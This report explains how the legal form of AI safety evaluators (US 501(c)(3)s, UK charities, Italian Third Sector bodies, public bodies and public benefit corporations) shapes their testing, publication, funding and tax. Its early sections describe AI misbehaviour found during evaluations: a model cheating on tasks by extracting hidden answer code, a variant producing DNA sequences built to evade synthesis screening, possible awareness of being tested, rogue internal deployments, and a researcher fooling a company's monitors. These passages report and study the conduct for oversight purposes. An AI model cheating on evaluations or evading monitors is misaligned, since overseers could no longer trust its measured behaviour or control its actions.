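# How the legal form of nonprofit evaluators shapes what AI safety testing they can do

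## What do AI evaluators do, and what legal forms do they take?

AI evaluators are outside organizations that test a developer's AI models or check its claims about their safety. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The field is young. The British government began building its testing team in November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. METR, a Californian nonprofit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, became a standalone organization a month later, according to its *Updates*.

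Evaluators include nonprofits, companies and government offices. An evaluator's legal form determines what purposes it may pursue, who may take profit out of it and who supervises it. Other factors explain much of what outsiders attribute to nonprofit status, such as whether an evaluator takes developers' money or can publish freely.

### Testing models, reviewing reports, assessing companies

An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Testers give the model tasks, score the results and judge what the scores mean for risk. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish building a test from running it and interpreting the result. They add that these activities overlap, since interpreting a score correctly can require close knowledge of how the test was built.

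SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the nonprofit, which specializes in biological risk, tested OpenAI's model before its June 2026 release to a limited group of trusted organizations. SecureBio's staff gave the model four sets of hard questions and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. On one set, which covers niche knowledge held by only a handful of specialists, the model scored 68%, about nine points above its predecessor. Three further tests gave the model software tools and a multi-step task. In one of them, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them, and it recovered on average 82% of the original tools' performance. SecureBio's virologists and molecular biologists then questioned the model manually.

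SecureBio's results depended heavily on which version of the model it tested. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" variant, which lacks the usual filters and trained refusals of dangerous requests. One task called for genetic sequences that would evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. The ordinary launch candidate refused, while the railfree variant set a new high score, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the ordinary version, it would have recorded a refusal without learning whether the model could do the task.

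Evaluators also have to judge how to interpret scores. METR (2026) ran the same model on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on that setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

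An evaluator can also leave the testing to the developer and check the developer's reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR, which worked from an unredacted copy, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model might notice when it was being tested, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests look more reassuring than they should. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that is not available to anyone deciding whether to release a new model.

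Reviews of this kind can still raise substantive objections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI might speed up AI research before automating it fully. But a reviewer does not build its own case, and it has to trust many of the developer's statements.

The broadest kind of work covers a whole company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of single models cannot settle how risky a developer is, because harm can also come from poor information security, bad internal decisions, or a model that the company uses internally but never releases. They define frontier AI auditing as outsiders using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.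 They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of company-level assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the company's countermeasures.

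Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Testing a finished model could not have revealed these weaknesses. METR now considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its release. METR is judging its own method, but the reasoning seems sound, since a company's internal agents can do damage even if they are never released to the public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

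One organization can do all of these things. Between September and November 2026, METR published results from a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 and a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring, as well as reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report.

### The five forms

Suppose an evaluator has an annual budget of 10 million, in dollars, pounds or euros depending on where it is based, and most of the money comes from two donors. A frontier developer offers it 3 million to test a model before release, and the testing would cost 2 million. The evaluator's legal form determines what may happen to the remaining 1 million.

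A 501(c)(3) is a US nonprofit that is exempt from income tax because it exists for purposes such as charity, education or science. It is named after the section of the tax code that exempts it. 501(c)(3) is a tax status, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognizes after founders set up a corporation or trust under state law. Charity in the UK is also a status, which a company or a trust may hold. A UK charity must have only charitable purposes and serve the public benefit. An ETS (*Ente del Terzo Settore*) is an Italian nonprofit that has entered the national Third Sector register and follows the Third Sector Code of 2017.

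A public body here means a testing organization that is part of a government or the European Commission. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. PBCs are sometimes confused with California's "nonprofit public benefit corporations", which are the state's ordinary charitable corporations and have no shareholders.

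| Legal form | Who supervises it | What happens to a surplus | What happens to its assets if it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) | The IRS and state attorneys general | It stays in the organization, for its exempt purposes | They go to other exempt purposes, or to government for public use |
| UK charity | The Charity Commission in England and Wales; separate regulators in Scotland and Northern Ireland | It stays in the charity, for its charitable purposes | They go to the same or similar charitable purposes |
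| ETS | The offices of the Third Sector register and the Ministry of Labour | It stays in the organization, for its stated activities | They go to other Third Sector bodies, after the register office gives its opinion |
| Public body | Ministers and legislatures, or the Commission for an EU office | There are no owners; public budget rules govern unspent money | They stay with the state or the EU |
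| PBC | No dedicated regulator; shareholders can sue the directors | Shareholders may receive it as dividends | Shareholders receive what is left after creditors |

American and British charities and Italian Third Sector bodies are all subject to a rule against distributing profit, which economists call the non-distribution constraint. They may make a profit, but they may not hand it to founders, members, directors or anyone else who controls them. Italy makes a limited exception for some social enterprises, a special class of ETS. If the invented evaluator ended the year 1 million ahead, it could spend the money on next year's research whether it was a charity or a PBC, but it could pay the money to investors only if it was a PBC.

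Insiders could evade the rule by taking the profit as salary, so pay has to be reasonable for the work. The Italian code treats pay more than 40% above the relevant collective agreement as a disguised distribution of profit. It makes an exception where a body needs specialist skills for certain fields, including scientific research. An Italian evaluator would probably need that exception, since it hires from the same pool of engineers as AI companies.

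For a donor, the rules on closing an organization matter as much as the ban on dividends. If the hypothetical evaluator shut down with 4 million left after paying its debts, the money would go to similar work elsewhere if it were a charity, but to its shareholders if it were a PBC.

### Who has which form

METR is a 501(c)(3) funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. FAR.AI, which does safety research and tests models for developers, incorporated as a 501(c)(3) in October 2022, according to *We are committed to transparency*, the page where it posts its tax-exemption application and annual returns. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is also a 501(c)(3), but it does little evaluation itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make auditing effective and universal, with a few pilot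 audits of its own. Transluce describes itself on the funding site Manifund as a nonprofit lab that builds automated tools for overseeing AI.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it is now a public benefit corporation (PBC). It offers a monitoring tool for AI agents alongside its research.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Main work |
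|---|---|---|
| METR | 501(c)(3) | Model tests, reviews of risk reports, company assessments |
| FAR.AI | 501(c)(3) | Safety research and paid testing |
| AVERI | 501(c)(3) | Research on auditing, with pilot audits planned |
| SecureBio | US nonprofit | Tests for biological misuse |
| Transluce | US nonprofit | Tools for automated oversight |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Tests for scheming; a monitoring product |
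| UK AI Security Institute | Public body, within the UK science and technology department | Tests of capabilities that may pose risks |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Public body, within the Department of Commerce | Tests for national security risks |
| EU AI Office | Public body, within the European Commission | Oversight of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act |

No organization in the table is a UK charity or an ETS, so this report uses the invented evaluator as its example for those two forms.

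### Where the limits on an evaluator come from

An evaluator's legal form, its contracts, the statutes that apply to its work, and its own policies can each restrict what it does. They are easy to confuse because any of them can keep it from running a test or publishing a finding.

METR was a 501(c)(3) throughout its 2026 work, but its freedom to publish varied with its contracts. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The agreements for the company-level pilot gave the four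 developers no such right of approval over the public report. According to METR, they did let a company leave silently partway through, and they gave each company a redaction right, the power to remove its own non-public information.

Statutes mostly regulate activities, regardless of who carries them out. Export control rules, which SecureBio mentions among the laws it works to follow, apply to charities and companies alike. A statute can also give a public body powers that private evaluators lack, as the EU AI Act does for the European Commission.

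Evaluators also set their own rules on taking money from developers, and these vary a good deal even within one legal form. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses free model access from them. FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical, reasoning that free work would subsidize private firms, and in *We are committed to transparency* it caps such income at 10% of its annual revenue. SecureBio sometimes asks firms to cover its costs but never lets funding depend on the results. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) advocates fair payment for evaluators in general. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator that needs repeat business from developers has a motive to produce favourable results.

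The hypothetical evaluator's funding policy largely determines how much it can accept from the developer. If it takes the full 3 million on top of its usual 10 million, the developer supplies about 23% of its income. Under a cap like FAR.AI's it could accept only about 1.1 million, and under a policy like METR's it could accept nothing. The board could relax such a policy at its next meeting, but if the evaluator were a charity, the board could not vote to pay its founders a dividend.

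## Does testing AI models count as a charitable purpose?

Testing AI models can be a charitable purpose, depending on whom the testing serves and what happens to the results. An evaluator that chooses its own questions and publishes the results has a charitable purpose under American and British law, and probably under Italian law too, but one that mainly sells private tests to developers probably does not.

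These conclusions rest on analogy, because neither the IRS nor any court appears to have published a ruling on AI safety testing. The closest American decisions concern fire hazards, boats, drugs, cargo containers and steel. METR and FAR.AI are already 501(c)(3)s, but IRS recognition settles only the status of the organization that applied.

### The two purposes in US tax law

Section 501(c)(3) of the *Internal Revenue Code* lists the purposes that can qualify an organization for tax exemption. Two of them, "scientific" and "testing for public safety", could describe AI evaluation, and an evaluator needs only one. The IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a Treasury regulation, defines both terms.

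Under the regulation, scientific research must be in the public interest, and both basic and applied research can qualify. Research meets this requirement if its results are available to the public on equal terms, if the researchers do it for the US government or a state, or if it aims to benefit the public in another way, such as by producing information that the researchers publish. The government criterion covers only American governments, so METR could not use it for its contract with the EU's AI Office and would have to rely on publication or another public benefit.

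The regulation excludes activities that companies ordinarily carry out as part of their commercial or industrial operations, such as "the ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products". This exclusion is the most difficult part of the regulation for AI evaluators. Developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities before release, so the IRS could regard similar tests by an outsider as ordinary product testing.

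Under the same regulation, public-safety testing "includes" checking whether consumer products, such as electrical goods, are safe for the general public to use. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-27* (2025), which is not an official statement of the law, concludes from the legislative history that Congress meant only consumer products, although the word "includes" might leave room for others. It defines consumer products as those that individuals or households buy for personal use. A chatbot subscription seems to fit this definition, but a model sold only to businesses does not.

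Whichever purpose an evaluator claims, it must also avoid private benefit, meaning an advantage to particular people or firms that is more than incidental. This rule is wider than the ban on distributing profit, which is aimed at insiders. In one example from the IRS regulation, a museum exhibits and sells the work of local artists and passes 90% of the price on to them. The artists have no role in running the museum, but it still breaks the rule because its main activity serves their private interests. In another example, a nonprofit teaches a course that belongs to its president's company and pays the company royalties. It breaks the rule even if the royalties are reasonable. By the same logic, an evaluator could not rebut a charge of private benefit merely by showing that the developer had paid a fair price.

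### Why few evaluators would choose public-safety testing

Section 509(a)(4) of the U.S. Code (2009) automatically excludes an organization that exists exclusively to test for public safety from being a private foundation, the class of 501(c)(3) that faces extra taxes and restrictions. Most other charities avoid that class by showing broad public support, which is harder for an evaluator that relies on two donors.

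Donors cannot deduct gifts for public safety testing from their taxable income, because section 170 of the tax code leaves such testing off its list of purposes. The estate and gift tax deductions leave it out too. According to the IRS guide, a private foundation that funds such testing makes a "taxable expenditure", on which it may owe tax. The foundation must also monitor and report on any grant to an organization classified as testing for public safety, whatever the grant is for. The IRS acknowledges in the guide that this status is in some respects worse than being a private foundation.

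Suppose the invented evaluator chose this route. Its two donors would lose their deductions if they were individuals, and could owe tax on their grants for testing if they were foundations. The route makes sense for a laboratory that is funded by fees and doesn't need donations. An evaluator that depends on donations would do better to establish a scientific purpose. An evaluator that names the wrong purpose on its application can still qualify, because the IRS has to grant exemption if the organization in fact operates exclusively for any exempt purpose.

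### What the IRS and the courts have decided

Congress added public-safety testing to the list in 1954 because Underwriters' Laboratories had lost a tax case. The laboratory tested manufacturers' products for fire and other insured hazards and put its label on those that passed. In *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it was neither charitable nor scientific. Fire insurers controlled it, and 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of insurance companies. Nearly all its income came from manufacturers' fees, which left a profit of about $183,000 in 1937. The court ruled against it even though it had never paid a dividend and used modern laboratory methods, which the court called "science for the sake of business". The court also noted that the laboratory did not publicize product failures.

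A similar organization soon qualified under the new purpose. In *Rev. Rul. 65-61* (1965), the IRS granted exemption to a nonprofit that tested stoves, fuel tanks, navigation lights and other equipment for pleasure boats. Its sponsoring members were mostly boat and engine manufacturers and marine insurers, manufacturers paid for the tests, and products that passed carried its label. It closely resembled Underwriters' Laboratories in these respects. But it charged no more than its costs, published its standards and worked with the Coast Guard, and the law now recognized safety testing as an exempt purpose. The IRS added that gifts to the nonprofit were not deductible.

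Three years later, in *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS set a limit that matters more for AI. It refused exemption to an organization that ran clinical trials for pharmaceutical companies. The companies chose the drugs, supplied all the organization's income and used the results to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell. The results were also freely available for publication in journals. The IRS classed clinical testing as an ordinary part of a drug company's business, regardless of the testers' skill. It also reasoned that a drug is not a consumer product until the FDA approves it, so the trials were a service to the manufacturer rather than public-safety testing.

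In *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978), the IRS extended this reasoning to voluntary certification by a nonprofit that certified cargo containers. Companies could sell containers without a certificate, but ports might delay uncertified ones or turn them away. The IRS found that certification mainly helped manufacturers and shippers do business, that the safety standards chiefly protected workers who handled containers, and that the public benefited only incidentally. It distinguished the boating case because households buy boat equipment but not cargo containers.

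The most recent of these precedents concerns audits of companies, which are similar to the newest kind of AI evaluation. In *Quality Auditing Co. v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 2000), a nonprofit inspected steel fabricators' quality controls for a certification program run by the industry's trade body. The trade body's previous auditor, a for-profit company, would not reinvest enough of its fees in training, so the trade body funded a nonprofit whose fees were meant to match its costs. The court accepted that public safety is a charitable aim and that the audits made buildings and bridges safer, but it denied tax exemption because the audits also served the trade body and the fabricators to a substantial degree. Fabricators paid for certification to win contracts, the individual audit reports stayed private, and the auditor never inspected a finished structure that the public would use.

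The IRS has applied these precedents to AI once, though not to safety testing. *Determination Letter 202422013* (2024) refused exemption to a nonprofit that ran AI programming competitions. A technology company hosted the contests, its parent supplied most of the prize money, and sponsors gained access to potential recruits. The IRS compared the work to the drug trials and to routine software development and testing, and objected that the activities benefited "the entire for-profit industry that develops AI". The letter is not a precedent, and the applicant did not contest it. Still, it shows that the IRS is willing to apply the drug ruling to an AI nonprofit, even one that released its software openly.

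### Does the drug ruling apply to AI models before release?

There is a good argument that the IRS's reasons for denying charitable status to a drug tester also apply to testing AI models. An unreleased model, like an unapproved drug, is not yet available to the public, so by the IRS's reasoning it is not a consumer product. The developer chooses which model to submit and can cite a favourable result at launch. If the developer also pays for the test, the test looks like a service to the developer. An evaluator could not distinguish itself by its staff's expertise or its freedom to publish, because the drug tester had both.

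The IRS refused exemption in the container case even though the manufacturers did not need certificates to sell their products. An evaluator would therefore have a weak argument if it said its work differs from the drug trials because drug companies needed those trials to get FDA approval, whereas a developer may be free to release a model without an outside test.

AI evaluators have a better argument because of the nature of their work. Ordinary testing checks a product against a known requirement, but AI evaluators are often still working out what to measure and how. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which varied widely depending on how METR treated cheating, is useful mainly to people trying to improve the science of measurement. The public also has a more direct stake than it did with cargo containers. If someone used a model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims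 would never have bought or used the model.

Funding could matter as much as either point. Companies supplied all the drug tester's income, and testing for them was its principal activity. METR takes no money from AI developers, so comparing it to a contract laboratory is much harder. FAR.AI caps its income from developers, which gives it a similar but weaker defence. The invented evaluator would be more open to the comparison because almost a quarter of its income comes from one developer. The regulation doesn't set a percentage at which paid testing becomes too much, so the evaluator's lawyers could not tell it what share would be safe.

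The drug ruling probably covers an evaluator that depends on fees from developers for pre-release tests, but probably not one that uses donations to study models and publishes its methods and findings, even if the models are unreleased.

Company-level assessments raise a separate difficulty. The Tax Court counted it against the steel auditor that the auditor examined procedures instead of finished structures, and the frontier AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are also designed to examine procedures. An evaluator could distinguish itself from the steel auditor by publishing its findings and staying independent of any industry body. Private audits commissioned by a developer or trade association to reassure customers would be uncomfortably similar to the steel auditor's work.

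An organization can also qualify as charitable under US law by "lessening the burdens of government," which the steel auditor argued without success. Under the Tax Court's test, a government must consider the activity its own responsibility, and the organization must actually relieve the government of some of that work. Many state highway departments required steel certification, but none had delegated inspection to the auditor. An AI evaluator would have a stronger claim if a law gave it the job of testing models against government standards, but a government's interest in reading its reports would not be enough.

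### Publication as a condition of charitable research

Companies can sponsor charitable research in the United States if the public gets the results. *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) covers a scientific nonprofit that did research under contract for private companies, which paid for the work and owned any patents. The IRS ruled that the research was in the public interest if the nonprofit published the results promptly, but was an unrelated trade or business if it withheld them or delayed publication to suit the sponsor's business.

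A press release is not enough for the IRS, because publication has to include substantially all the information about the results that would be useful to the interested public. It also has to come reasonably soon after the work ends. The ruling allows time to file for patents, but not a delay that lets the sponsor control when the results are disclosed. A developer that insists on silence until launch could therefore create a tax problem for the evaluator. A wait of a few weeks might still count as reasonably prompt, but a delay of a year would be hard to defend.

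AI evaluators sometimes have a better reason for secrecy than a sponsor's business interests. Publishing a successful answer to SecureBio's DNA-screening task, for example, could help an attacker. The 1976 ruling does not address secrecy meant to protect the public. An evaluator could make the plausible but untested argument that such research is "directed toward benefiting the public" even if it publishes only the scores and an outline of the method. The argument would rest on the regulation's wording, which lists publication as one of several examples of public benefit.

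### British and Italian purposes

In England and Wales, section 2 of the *Charities Act 2011* requires a charitable purpose to be on a statutory list and to be for the public benefit. The list has no separate category for product testing, but it includes the advancement of education and of science. The Charity Commission's *Charitable purposes* gives research foundations and think tanks as examples under education. An evaluator should have little trouble finding a suitable heading.

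Public benefit is the harder part, because section 4 of the *Charities Act 2011* forbids any presumption that a particular kind of purpose provides it. The Charity Commission's *Public benefit rules for charities* requires the benefit to be identifiable and, where necessary, provable by evidence. Harm from the purpose must not outweigh the benefit. The purpose must also serve the public or a sufficient section of it. Under the Commission's *Public benefit* guidance, any personal benefit must be incidental, meaning that it is a necessary result or by-product of carrying out the purpose. If a developer fixes a flaw after reading a charity's published report, the developer's gain is a by-product of informing the public.

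The duty to publish comes from case law. In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1982), the High Court held that a research trust is ordinarily charitable only if its subject is useful, it intends to share the knowledge, and the public or an important section of it benefits. The Charity Commission's *Research by higher education* guidance, written for universities and the companies that fund them, allows some private benefit if it furthers a main charitable aim, and explains how institutions can benefit from research that is not charitable. An evaluator that withheld dangerous details could cite the rule that harm must not outweigh benefit, but it would still need to publish something useful.

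In Italy, a Third Sector entity (ETS) must carry on, exclusively or principally, one or more of the activities "of general interest" listed in article 5 of the Third Sector Code, on a nonprofit basis and for civic, solidarity or social purposes. The most relevant to AI testing is "scientific research of particular social interest". The Code does not define the phrase or mention AI. The word "particular" suggests that an applicant must show more than scientific research alone. Research on whether models could help cause mass casualties seems a strong candidate. Article 5 does not expressly require publication, but an applicant would find it hard to explain the social interest of findings that only one company could read.

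### Three cases

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator is considering three projects: a benchmark it would publish, the developer's 3 million test, whose results would stay confidential, and a safety certificate the developer could use in its marketing. The likely answers for each legal form follow.

| Legal form | Published benchmark | Confidential test | Marketing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) | Scientific research | Unrelated business, so only a limited part of its work | Doubtful; strongest for a consumer product |
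| UK charity | Charitable, under education or science | Not charitable research | Charitable only if the developer's gain is incidental |
| ETS | Probably research of particular social interest | Probably only a secondary activity | Probably only a secondary activity |
| Public body | Allowed if within its mandate | Allowed if within its mandate | Allowed if within its mandate |
| PBC | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

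A PBC needs no charitable purpose, and the law or ministerial decision that created a public body defines its purpose. The difficult questions are therefore about the three nonprofit forms.

An evaluator that publishes a benchmark's questions, scoring method and results has the easiest case for charitable status in all three countries. Developers will use the benchmark to improve their products, but anyone else can use it too. However, evaluators often keep some questions private because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. Under the IRS regulation, an organization does not qualify as scientific if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial portion of the copyrights and processes from its research and does not make them available to the public. A private question set could fall under that rule. The evaluator could reduce the risk by letting any developer or researcher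 have a model scored on the same terms.

In the United States, the 1976 ruling comes close to deciding the case of a confidential test. If the developer has a business reason for keeping the results secret, the test is unrelated business, however difficult the science. In *Determination Letter 202242010* (2022), which also has no force as precedent, the IRS refused exemption to a planned grain-processing test facility, partly because private companies could keep their results secret.

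An established evaluator would not necessarily lose its exemption over one such contract. The IRS regulation allows a scientific organization to do some research outside its exempt purposes, as long as that is not its primary purpose. In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (W.D. Mo. 1983), a research nonprofit disputed $461,958 of tax, and the government did not challenge its exemption. But the regulation's general rule is stricter and allows only an insubstantial part of an organization's activities to fall outside its exempt purposes. The contracted testing, which costs 2 million, would make up about a sixth of the invented evaluator's spending once that cost is included. The evaluator could probably keep its exemption after one such contract, but taking them on regularly would be riskier.

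A UK charity could not call the same test charitable research, because it would not intend to share the knowledge. An ETS would struggle to show a particular social interest and would probably have to treat the contract as a secondary activity, which the Code permits within limits. In each country, the evaluator could improve its position by negotiating a right to publish the substance of the results.

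In the United States, whether certifying an AI model counts as a charitable purpose depends partly on who buys the model. If households buy it as a chatbot, the evaluator can cite the boating ruling, especially if it charges no more than its costs, publishes its standards and accepts every developer on equal terms. If companies buy it as a component of their software, the container ruling is a closer match. Frontier developers often sell the same model both ways, and no legal authority addresses that situation. Even if the evaluator won on the boating ruling, it could not offer its donors a deduction if it existed exclusively for such testing.

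In Britain, the answer depends on whether the developer's commercial advantage is a by-product of protecting the public or the reason for the project. Article 5 of the Italian Code has no heading for product certification, and applying an established standard is hard to classify as research. The evaluator could avoid much of this trouble by publishing a full report instead of a certificate, whether the model did well or badly. The developer could still quote a good report in its advertising, but it could not buy a certification label from the evaluator.

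## Can a nonprofit evaluator charge for its tests?

Nonprofit evaluators in the United States, Britain and Italy can charge more for their tests than the tests cost. The three countries differ in how they tax the profit and in how much paid work they allow. For the invented evaluator, tax would take at most about 4% of the developer's 3 million. The limits on paid work and on staff pay matter more than the tax.

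For tax purposes, the test costs more than the 2 million it would add to the evaluator's spending, because it also uses offices, managers and computers that the evaluator already pays for. If a fair share of these overheads is 0.5 million, the test costs 2.5 million and makes a profit of 0.5 million, even though it leaves the evaluator with 1 million more than it would otherwise have had.

### Related and unrelated income in the United States

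A 501(c)(3) pays no income tax on profits from work substantially related to its exempt purpose. The work itself must contribute to that purpose, and using the profits to pay for research is not enough. Under a 1976 IRS ruling, a promptly published test should qualify, but one the developer keeps secret for business reasons does not.

The U.S. Code's *Imposition of tax on unrelated business income of charitable, etc., organizations* taxes unrelated profits at the ordinary corporate rate, now 21%. The evaluator would owe about $105,000 on its $500,000 profit from a confidential test, before any state tax. It would owe nothing if the test were related to its charitable purpose. A company would pay the same rate. Congress created the tax in 1950 partly to stop charities from undercutting companies that pay tax.

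The tax depends on how the evaluator divides its overheads. If the IRS rejected the division and allowed only the $2 million of added spending, the taxable profit would be $1 million and the tax would double to $210,000. An evaluator that plans to sell tests should record how much time its staff spend on each one.

The U.S. Code's *Unrelated business taxable income* limits the tax to a business that is "regularly carried on". Income from a single test might therefore not be taxed. Income from a contract to test each new model before release probably would be, because commercial testing companies work in the same way.

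Some research income is free of tax even if the work is unrelated. Baylor University's *400.8 Research* (2022), part of the university's guidance for its own staff, summarizes the three exclusions, which are in section 512(b)(7) to (9) of the tax code:

- Section 512(b)(7) covers research for the US government and its agencies, and for state and local governments.
- Section 512(b)(8) covers research that a college, university or hospital does for anyone.
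- Section 512(b)(9) covers research for anyone by an organization that exists primarily to do fundamental research and makes the results freely available to the public.

These rules favour universities. A university laboratory could run the developer's confidential test without owing tax on the fee, as long as the test counted as research. An independent evaluator would have to show that fundamental research is its main work. Measuring how well AI models perform long tasks might be fundamental research, but checking whether one model can help make a pathogen looks like applied research. The exclusion for government work would cover a contract with CAISI but not one with a foreign government.

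None of the three exclusions covers ordinary commercial testing, as Baylor University notes. If the IRS saw a pre-release test as routine product testing, even a university would owe tax on the income from it.

An evaluator could also earn untaxed income by licensing its private question set or testing software to developers for a royalty, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) excludes most royalties from unrelated income. It could not avoid the tax by calling the whole $3 million a royalty, because most of that money would pay for its staff's work.

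### When paid work threatens the exemption

The IRS can revoke a nonprofit's tax exemption if the evaluator's unrelated testing grows too large, even if it has paid all the tax it owes on that testing.

The regulations set no specific percentage of income that can come from confidential testing, but the evaluator would probably keep its tax exemption if it took one confidential contract. Three a year would supply 47% of its income, and the IRS could reasonably conclude that it had become primarily a testing business. Charging for published tests puts the exemption at much less risk, because those tests are part of the exempt purpose.

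An evaluator that wants to sell many confidential tests can do so through a taxable subsidiary. This helps protect the evaluator's tax exemption but saves little tax. An American company can deduct gifts to charity only up to 10% of its taxable income, so the subsidiary would still pay tax on most of its profit even if it gave the evaluator all of that profit.

### British trading rules

British tax law treats a charity's sales as trading even if the charity will spend the profits on good causes. *Annex iv* (2025), guidance from the tax authority HMRC, divides trading into charitable and non-charitable. The main charitable kind is "primary purpose trading", in which the sale itself carries out the charity's stated purpose, as when a school charges fees or a hospital charges patients. The profits, however large, are exempt from tax if the charity uses them for its charitable purposes.

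A published test could qualify as primary purpose trading if the evaluator's governing document included research into AI safety. The evaluator could then charge the developer £3 million and keep the whole £500,000 profit. A confidential test would not qualify, because it is not charitable research.

A small-trading exemption covers other sales, but its limit is much too low for this contract. A charity with an income above £320,000 may have non-charitable sales of up to £80,000 a year. The limit applies to turnover, so the whole £3 million fee counts towards it, and that fee is more than 37 times the limit. HMRC's guidance still gave the £80,000 limit in December 2025, and according to Charity Tax Group's *Small trade concession* the limits last changed in April 2019.

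NCVO's *Charity trading and tax* explains that a charity that exceeds the limit owes tax on all its profit from these sales, not just on the part above £80,000. A charity that reasonably expected to stay below the limit can claim some relief, with cash-flow forecasts or minutes of meetings as evidence. The invented evaluator could not claim this relief because it would know the fee when it signed the contract.

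If the evaluator did the confidential test itself, it would owe £125,000 in corporation tax, which is 25% of the £500,000 profit. Bloom Financials' *Do UK charities pay Corporation Tax?* gives 25% as the main rate for profits above £250,000.

The evaluator can avoid that bill by setting up a trading subsidiary, a separate company that it controls. The subsidiary signs the contract, does the test and gives the profit to the evaluator. ICAEW's *Does your charity need a trading subsidiary?* describes how such gifts use Gift Aid, the British tax relief for charitable donations. A company's gift reduces its taxable income, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees trading and tax*. If the subsidiary gave the evaluator all £500,000 within nine months of the end of its accounting year, it would owe no corporation tax.

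This makes Britain the most favourable of the three countries for confidential testing. Unlike an American subsidiary, a British one can deduct a gift of its entire profit.

A subsidiary can also be compulsory. Under the British government's *Charity trading* guidance, a charity must use one for non-charitable trading that puts it at significant risk of losing money. A fixed-price test could easily carry that risk, because the developer might supply the model late or the testers might need much more computing power than planned.

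The subsidiary needs money to pay testers before the developer pays the fee. If the charity lends it that money, the trustees must be able to justify the loan as a sound use of charitable funds. The subsidiary should pay the charity for the staff and offices it uses. It owes tax on any profit it keeps, but if it gives away all its profit every year, it builds up no reserve for a bad contract.

Some contracts combine both kinds of work. Suppose the developer paid £2 million for a published evaluation and £1 million for private advice on fixing the model. HMRC would treat these as two trades, and the evaluator would have to divide its income and costs between them on a reasonable basis. If the profit split in the same proportion as the fees, about £167,000 of it would be taxable. The evaluator could do the published evaluation itself and have the subsidiary give the advice.

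Value added tax (VAT) follows different rules. *Annex iv* does not distinguish between charitable and non-charitable trading for VAT, so even a published test can be a business activity. If the developer were British, the evaluator would normally add 20% VAT, or £600,000, to the bill. Most developers could reclaim the VAT, so the main burden on the evaluator would be paperwork.

### Italian limits on secondary activities

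Under article 6 of the Third Sector Code, an ETS can do work outside the Code's list of general-interest activities if its statute allows it and the work is "secondary and instrumental" to its main activities. The Italian Revenue Agency's *Circolare N. 1/E* (2026) interprets "instrumental" broadly enough to include work done only to fund the main activity. A confidential test could therefore count as instrumental even if it added nothing to public knowledge.

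*DM 19.05.21 n.107* (2021), a decree from the labour ministry, defines "secondary". Each year, revenue from secondary activities must be no more than 30% of the organization's total revenue, or no more than 66% of its total costs. An ETS has to meet only one of these limits, and it must state in its accounts which one it used.

The evaluator would easily pass with one contract. The table starts with €10 million of donations and €10 million of ordinary costs, then adds more contracts on the same terms, each with a €3 million fee and €2 million of extra spending.

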